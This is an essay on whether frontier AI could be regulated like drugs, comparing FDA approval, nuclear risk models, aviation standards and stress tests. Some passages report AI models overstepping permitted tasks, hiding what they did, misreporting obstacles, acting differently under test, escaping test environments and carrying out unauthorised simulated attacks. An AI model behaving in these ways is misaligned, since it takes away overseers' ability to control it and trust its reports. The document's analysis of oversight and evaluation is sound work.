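Researchers measured the damage from leaded petrol only after millions of children had breathed it. A drug company, by contrast, has to test a new drug on volunteers and convince the FDA that it works and is acceptably safe before selling it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI developers to face the same requirement. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at about a billion dollars. That is close to published estimates of the cost of developing a typical new drug when those estimates include spending on drugs that fail.

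### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new compound on cells and animals, then applies to the FDA to test it on people. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, and look for toxic effects and tolerable doses. Phase II trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase III trials often involve between 300 and 3,000 patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

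Researchers normally decide at random which patients get the drug, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. If heart attacks are more common in the treated group than chance could explain, the drug is the likely cause. This is why a placebo trial settled the argument about Vioxx when injury reports could not.

The company then sends the FDA an application containing the trial results, animal data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The agency's scientists check the analysis, and the agency can approve the drug, ask for more evidence or refuse. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because the company abandons them after poor results. The FDA can still require further studies of a drug it approves.

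### Why the power to refuse produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation works because it combines required tests with the power to block a product. A government could have either power without the other. A company left to itself would stop testing once it expected to profit from a launch. The FDA usually wants more proof than that, so the company runs more trials, using methods the agency accepts because other results wouldn't help it win approval. Companies also have a reason not to mislead the FDA about a current drug, because doing so puts the next one at risk and they make most of their money from their newest drugs.

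Companies behave differently once they no longer need permission to sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Some of the others may not have been due yet, but the companies were already selling the drugs and had little to gain from finishing quickly.

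The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, draws a similar lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report treats the FDA as a producer of information as much as a safety regulator. Before the agency existed, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked, and they kept most of what they knew private. AI developers are in a similar position now.

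### The cost of waiting

Testing delays good drugs as well as bad ones. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too.

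William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients got many new drugs years earlier. He argued that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans waited years before their doctors could prescribe this class of drug after a heart attack, but they also avoided practolol's injuries.

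A later reform provides better evidence. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. Faster review was therefore well worth it. Because companies still had to run the trials and the FDA only read the results sooner, the finding is a good argument for a well-staffed regulator, but not for dropping the tests.

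Deaths from delayed drug approval are also a diffuse harm. A patient injured by an approved drug can complain to the FDA or a newspaper, but the family of someone who died waiting seldom knows that a drug in testing would have helped, so an agency that responds mainly to visible victims will tend to approve drugs too late.

Even so, trials miss many safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32 per cent), a significant safety problem emerged, typically about four years after approval. Only three left the market for safety reasons, and most of the rest received stronger warnings, so the FDA was not necessarily wrong to approve them. The trials had often been too short or too small to reveal the problem.

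### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of patients, and a company tests it on *n* people. If patients' outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

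If none of the 3,000 people in a trial is injured, the company can therefore exclude only injury rates above about 1 in 1,000. The drug in the opening example injured the liver of 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have a 74 per cent chance of missing that injury, and the company would need 30,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

Drug reviewers look for milder, more common injuries that can signal a risk of severe ones too rare to show up in a trial. Roughly one in ten patients who develop jaundice because a drug has damaged their liver cells goes on to liver failure. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 should therefore cause jaundice in about one in 1,000, which a trial of 3,000 people would probably reveal. For AI agents, blocked attempts to escape a test environment might serve the same purpose.

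Testing software is much cheaper than testing on patients. If a developer runs a million automated conversations without a failure, it can exclude failure rates above about three in a million. That would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion real conversations. This limit also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are doubtful for AI. If the developer wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, its 3,000 tests might be little more informative than 30, which would exclude only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

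Adversaries are a worse problem for testing because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding none of them. But an attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last, and can reuse and share any prompt that works, so the rate at which the safeguards fail against him may approach 100 per cent.

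The calculation also depends on the model staying the same. If a developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, the old failure rate may no longer apply, and the developer cannot simply add new tests to the old total. A drug's molecule, by contrast, is the same for every patient.

The rule is useful for judging reassuring results. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after the security firm Irregular had tested its hacking skills. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model broke into a fully protected target, and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Even if those 15 were a random sample of well-protected systems, the result would exclude only success rates above about 18 per cent. (For such small numbers, 3/*n* slightly overstates the limit.)

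### Six conditions for approving AI

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell identified six conditions that allow approval regulation to work for drugs, and doubted that frontier AI met them. The last column of the table applies these conditions to evidence from 2026.

| Condition | How drugs meet it | Does frontier AI meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law covers a specific molecule | Partly |
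| Identifiable companies | One sponsor submits the dossier | Yes for leading developers; no for many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Reviewers know the likely injuries and how to count them | Partly for dangerous abilities; no for catastrophic harm |
| Visible testing | Companies need permission for human trials | Partly, and mostly by choice |
| Visible development | It is hard to sell a medicine without doctors, pharmacies and insurers noticing | Partly |
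| A manageable industry with supporting institutions | A limited number of firms, and medical professions with their own standards | Yes for the number of leading firms; no for the institutions |

A named release such as GPT-6 Astra is harder to define as a product than its name suggests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and users can retrain a model or build it into a larger system, and either step may change its risks. New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A regulator would have had three versions to consider within eleven weeks, while the FDA normally allows itself about ten months to review one drug.

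Unlike a rejected drug, which can sit safely on a shelf, an unreleased model can be stolen or can cause damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who think some of their unreleased models may never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. Approval at the point of sale would therefore come too late for some dangers, and a regulator might need to review the largest training runs or the first internal use.

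The second condition is the easiest to meet because the leading developers are few and well known. It is harder to meet when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then download and modify the model. The many smaller firms that build products on other companies' models also tend to lack the money and inside information to test them thoroughly.

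Carpenter and Ezell consider the third condition perhaps the most serious obstacle. Drug reviewers know to check the liver and have decades of data on how liver damage develops. No comparable warning signs exist for an AI catastrophe. Tests of particular abilities, however, have become quite precise. Infobae reports on an internal OpenAI test that used recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could cap such a score but would not know how many attacks the cap prevented. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

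Developers already publish something like a dossier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers misuse, deception and obedience to restrictions, and includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation company Apollo Research. But the developer decides what goes into it, and nobody has the power to reject it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but AISI cannot stop a release. In the United States, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a planned framework for government review before release as voluntary, and which models it would cover was still undecided. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than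 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

A regulator could learn from data centre operators that someone is developing a frontier model, because training one takes so much computing power that the supplier should notice. This method becomes less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, or if they move to countries with weaker rules.

The final condition is that people other than the regulator can also turn a product down. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug that the FDA has approved, and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute calls this a second line of defence. Nobody provides this check when a company connects a chatbot to its customer records.

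American law also provides no general power to refuse approval for an AI model. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, claims the country has no licensing, no independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt frontier AI. The last claim is slightly overstated, because export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which also describes bills that would create clearer powers. But an export restriction does not require a developer to test anything, so it cannot produce the evidence that approval regulation does.

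Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to refuse most medicines, and testing methods developed over the following decades. They admit that learning from experience has a drawback when the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

### Approving uses, and approving changes in advance

AI Now Institute is more optimistic, mainly because it would apply the FDA's methods to finished applications. It thinks the methods suit these much better than the general models underneath, because a regulator can test a product against its stated purpose. A hospital could compare an AI system that prioritises emergency patients with its existing procedure, but nobody could list everything a general model might do. For general models, AI Now Institute suggests looking at how financial regulation treats risks to the whole system.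 It would also require developers to document those models so that others can test what they build on them.

The institute puts unusual weight on whether a product works. If software for choosing job applicants picks no better than chance, a regulator has no reason to tolerate even a small bias. Requiring proof that a product works could therefore remove some sources of diffuse harm without anyone measuring the harm. It would do little to prevent a biological attack, since an attacker doesn't need an approved product.

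AI Now Institute quotes two critics of AI licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say it would lead to "technological stagnation". The institute also concedes that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drug companies. A billion-dollar testing programme would put most start-ups out of business, and a long review would delay useful products, as it delayed heart drugs.

This objection is strong for ordinary software but weaker for frontier models. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. A billion dollars would be about 0.2 per cent of that. Delay might well cost such a company more than the tests, so the burden would depend largely on how quickly the regulator worked.

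A December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve changes to a medical device in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

Suppose a program looks for tumours on scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every six months, as long as the new version misses no more than 5 per cent of tumours in any age group on a fixed set of images. If an update misses 7 per cent of tumours in patients over 70, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Similar plans could cover a cheaper version of a chatbot or a change to the requests it refuses. They would work badly for a new frontier model, because its developer often discovers what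 the model can do only after training it, and so can't write tests for those abilities in advance.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Randomised trials can measure some of the dangers of general models. The best example is a trial of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual misuse filters switched off.

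Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that is not known to cause disease. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

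Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a 26 per cent reduction in that chance to a 162 per cent increase.

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core. Given the lower success rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

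The result still makes a very large average effect unlikely, since an eightfold increase would have taken the AI group's success rate to around 50 per cent. It also suggests that high scores on written biology tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows people how to handle equipment. A regulator could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not make typical beginners competent virologists within eight weeks.

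The result does not show that current models are safe, or that the 2025 models were safe whoever used them. Someone with scientific training might ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers. An average over 77 people is also weak evidence of what a rare, exceptionally talented beginner could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial could overstate the danger in that respect.

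The models also changed faster than the researchers could study them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 28th day of laboratory sessions, with 11 days left. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have released several generations of models since. A regulator that wanted current evidence would have to keep a laboratory and a standard set of tasks ready and repeat the trial with each major model.

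### Developers as their own regulators

Without a government agency to approve their models, developers run their own tests and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds called High and Critical for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a beginner meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could make a threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for the two levels.

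Reaching a threshold of this kind triggers stronger safeguards but does not necessarily prevent release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with tighter restrictions on what it would help users do.

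OpenAI did withhold the next version, but because of its behaviour rather than a capability threshold. It announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do and did not always disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

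The fault may have been connected to an improvement. Mint reports that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Drug companies face a similar choice when a higher dose works better but causes more side effects. Unlike OpenAI, they have to show the FDA their results for each dose.

OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a product it could have sold. Jackson (2026) agrees in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later illustrates why. Infobae reports that the new model left obstacles out of its accounts of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra had, and that OpenAI was still investigating the cause. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because that model reported its work inaccurately.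 The new omissions may have been less serious, but without comparable public results for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can easily tell whether it applied the same standard to both models.

The company has since described a process that looks more like the phases of a drug trial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. The company also now trains frontier models without live internet access. These reviews have the advantage of starting earlier than a rule on sales would. But OpenAI employees conduct them, and a board committee of the foundation that controls the company may oversee them. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's main rival. A drug company under similar pressure would still need the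 FDA's permission to sell its product.

Capability tests can establish whether a model is able to do something dangerous, but a regulator also has to know whether harm will follow. That depends on other facts, such as how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get past its safeguards, and how well their targets can defend themselves. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to exploit known flaws in Chrome would do little damage if everyone had installed the updates that fix them, but a great deal if hospitals had not.

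A model that passes every capability test can still cause harm. A chatbot can encourage a suicidal teenager without any expert knowledge, so no threshold for biology or hacking would stop its release. A regulator could test for this kind of harm more directly, for example by having trained actors play distressed users. For hacking or biological weapons, it would have to estimate each step between a model's ability and an actual injury.

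## Risk models: estimating accidents that have not yet happened

In the early 1970s, no American nuclear power plant had released a dangerous amount of radiation, so regulators could not calculate from past disasters how often one would happen. Engineers turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will occur from the probabilities of the failures that must combine to cause it. Researchers are now trying to do the same for AI.

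### A fault tree for a power cut

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep water moving over it, and most pumps need electricity. Suppose the local grid fails for several hours once every ten years. The plant has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 100.

A fault tree starts from the accident, here a total loss of power, and works backwards to its causes. The plant loses power only if the grid fails and both generators fail, so engineers multiply the three numbers: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Where any one of several failures would be enough to cause the accident, they add the probabilities instead, which is accurate enough when all of them are small. (An event tree works in the other direction, from a first failure to its possible consequences.)

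Engineers can't observe an event this rare, but they can measure each part of the calculation, because grid failures are common and a plant can test its generators every month. The result is only as accurate as the tree, which can be wrong in three ways.

| What the engineers got wrong | The truth | Total loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As above | Once in 100,000 years |
| A probability | Each generator fails 2 times in 100 | Once in 25,000 years |
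| Independence | One in ten generator failures, such as those from contaminated fuel, disables both | Once in about 9,000 years |
| A missing scenario | A flood every 1,000 years disables the grid and both generators | Once in about 1,000 years |

More generator tests would correct the first mistake and might expose the second. They would never reveal the third.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which examined two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team thought most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment building would hold back most of the radiation. The study's summary compared the danger from 100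 reactors with the danger from falling meteorites.

In 1978 a review panel appointed by the NRC praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

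The accident improved the study's reputation because its ranking of the dangers turned out to be more useful than its headline number. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, or about one in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. Since engineers find the risk of death hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a simpler target of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 100 American reactors, that allows an average of one damaged core a century. The goals guide the NRC's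 decisions but are not licence conditions.

### Predicted and actual meltdowns

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for a total of about 14,500 years. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of meltdowns in that time was 0.7. Five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The three at Fukushima had a common cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three in total. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of three or more accidents was only about 4 per cent.

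This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, who did not study Soviet reactors or Japanese tsunamis. In the United States alone, about a hundred reactors have run for half a century, or roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown. But this record cannot settle which of two estimates a factor of ten apart is right, because the probability of exactly one meltdown is about 20 per cent whether the true rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years or one in 2,000.

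Fukushima resembles the last two rows of the table. The earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami then disabled all but one of the site's emergency generators, several of which stood in basements. The plant's owner had designed it for a wave of about 6 metres, and water reached about 14. In 2008 the company's engineers had calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences.

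The Fukushima accident also exposed a gap in what the NRC's goals measure. Radiation caused no prompt deaths, but more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A regulator that counts only deaths near the plant could find such an accident acceptable.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require that any failure that would prevent a safe landing be "extremely improbable", which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

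The number came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each.

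No manufacturer can fly a prototype for 3 billion hours to confirm this. It must multiply the measured failure rates of components, as in the fault tree, and show that backup systems are independent. Software is harder because it does not wear out at a measurable rate, so aviation standards govern how programmers write, check and document it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the main standard.

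That record depends on a narrow meaning of "failure". In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The software worked as Boeing had designed it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it did not treat the fault as catastrophic and let the system rely on a single sensor.

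Five weeks later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that if Boeing changed nothing, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, even with 99 out of 100 crews responding correctly. The FAA had already warned pilots about the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

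Only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service at the time, so the FAA's estimate implied a roughly 1 per cent chance that one would crash in those three months. The estimate was probably much too low, most likely because crews found the emergency harder to handle than the analysts assumed. Even so, the estimate of 15 crashes was high enough to justify grounding the aircraft, but no rule required the FAA to do so.

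### Tests that were too gentle

Financial regulators use stress tests to check whether a company would survive a specified bad event. These tests don't require a probability for the event, so they seem well suited to Knightian uncertainty. They fail if the specified event is not bad enough.

Before 2008 a federal regulator regularly tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Both were still passing in early 2008, but the government had to take them over that September. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had used too mild a scenario for house prices, which eventually fell by roughly a quarter nationwide, and had never updated its model as lending changed. Banks made similar omissions in their own tests. Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy deepened the crisis, had left out its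 commercial property investments, for example.

A severe scenario would have required the companies to hold more capital, which is expensive, so they had a reason to prefer a mild one. AI developers choosing the scenarios for their own risk models would have the same incentive.

### Modelling a ransomware attack

AI risk models are recent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the field's methods as resting on a few publications. The most detailed come from SaferAI, a research organisation whose staff wrote the methodology that converts aviation's standard into years. Murray and colleagues object that developers' capability thresholds measure only a source of risk, and they set out to estimate the harm itself.

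Their calculation has six parts, which a simplified example with invented numbers can illustrate:

1. Choose a scenario. Criminals break into small companies, steal their data, lock their computers and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the number of attempts. If 100 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, there are 5,000.
3. Estimate the success rate without AI. At 8 per cent, 400 attacks succeed.
4. Estimate the uplift. Suppose AI lets the gangs make 6,000 attempts and raises their success rate to 10 per cent, so that 600 succeed.
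5. Estimate the loss per success, say $250,000.
6. Subtract the harm without AI ($100 million) from the harm with it ($150 million). The expected additional harm is $50 million a year.

Neither change was dramatic, but together they raised the harm by half because the model multiplies them.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. For ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, they divided the attack into steps and estimated the chance of completing each one without AI. Their most likely value for getting into the network was 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 25 to 90 per cent. For running malicious code once inside, it was 50 per cent, with a range of 20 to 90 per cent.

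Multiplying the most likely values for every step up to the theft of data gives about 8 per cent. The result would range from 0.2 per cent if every step were at the bottom of its range to 47 per cent if every step were at the top. Those extremes would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but less unlikely if one mistake, such as misjudging how skilled the gangs are, shifted every estimate in the same direction.

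The uplift is harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues used two public tests of hacking skill and asked specialists what would follow if a given task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably complete. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. The work took so long that the nine covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different specialists.

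In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage by a highly capable state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists' rationale was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall was an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated specialists' ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the worst outcomes and so lowered the average.

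The human specialists expected much larger increases than the simulated specialists did for the same scenario, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreement between the two groups is enough reason to follow that advice.

Their method also works poorly when losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but someone who studied 100 attacks would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the expensive one and putting the average at $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately. They also do not claim that it works for diffuse harm that builds up over time,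 such as labour market disruption.

### From $500 billion to a threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the question of when every developer should have to strengthen its safeguards. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI's help costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so most of the $500 billion is inferred.

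To assess what current AI can do, they relied on a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. In tests reported by the developers or the UK's AISI, no model released before April 2026 completed all 32. That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview over the internet, the additional harm would be about $67.9 billion a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, a figure they took from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, a developer would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 per cent of what open access would allow.

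The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. The total is proportional to the $500 billion figure, so the interval for that figure alone puts the total anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They did not calculate a combined range for all the uncertain inputs, which would be wider. They also left out any help that AI gives to defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the additional harm from phishing and other common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

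Comparing the total with $1 billion is also awkward because California's figure applies to a single incident, while about 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from unsophisticated crimes, few of which would approach $1 billion. The model was meant to set a threshold for catastrophe, but it mainly measured a diffuse harm. The result is still useful, since $50 billion of extra fraud would deserve a regulator's attention, but the remedy might be to improve bank security.

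Under the proposed threshold, which does not depend on the dollar figures, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the full 32-step attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget. To keep a single lucky result from triggering the rule, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This precaution has no effect, because the lower end of the chosen kind of interval is above zero after even one success.

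In practice, the rule is that one success is enough, which is defensible because a single success proves that the model can do the task. But the chance of triggering the rule then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. A regulator would have to fix the number of attempts, because developers would otherwise have a reason to run as few as possible.

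### Why there is no number for a biological attack

Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons but could not complete it. For cybercrime, they could check the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss against at least some real events. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable record for any of these three quantities. Specialists can estimate them, but there are no data to check the estimates against.

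The model's structure is still informative. An attacker must complete several stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials or practical skill. If an attacker already has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice can at most double the overall chance of success. If a practical stage has a 1 in 1,000 chance, help that raises it to 1 in 100 multiplies the overall chance by ten. Regulators should therefore worry most about AI that makes the hardest stages easier. Most existing tests measure knowledge, which is already plentiful. The trial of novices in a laboratory is a rare exception.

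Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also understate the danger. An attacker who has several ways to complete a stage may switch to another if one is blocked. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, an attacker who can try all of them has a 27 per cent chance of completing the stage.

Anterola and colleagues seem right to conclude that the framework can identify the missing evidence but cannot yet produce a threshold. In the opening example, estimates of the yearly risk of an attack differed by a factor of a thousand. A model of this kind would divide that disagreement into smaller ones about particular stages. Laboratory studies might settle a few of these, but the model would not show how many people want to carry out such an attack.

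### Choosing an acceptable level

Even with a perfect estimate, a regulator would still have to decide how much risk to allow. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting such thresholds with a margin of safety for estimation errors. If a regulator considered a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster intolerable and thought its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would require action at one in 10,000.

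One proposal is for companies, governments, researchers and civil society to jointly set "good, not perfect" thresholds that governments can adopt before a disaster. Its definition of intolerable risk is very broad, including inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" as well as mass-casualty weapons. This breadth is useful because it covers diffuse harm, which developers' own thresholds mostly ignore. But people disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome, and a numerical threshold can't resolve that disagreement.

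Levy and Perl propose a much narrower approach, in which a public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. An assessor would then test the system without needing to see inside it. For an automatic braking system, the assessor might make thousands of small random changes to images of a road and measure how often the system misclassifies what they show.

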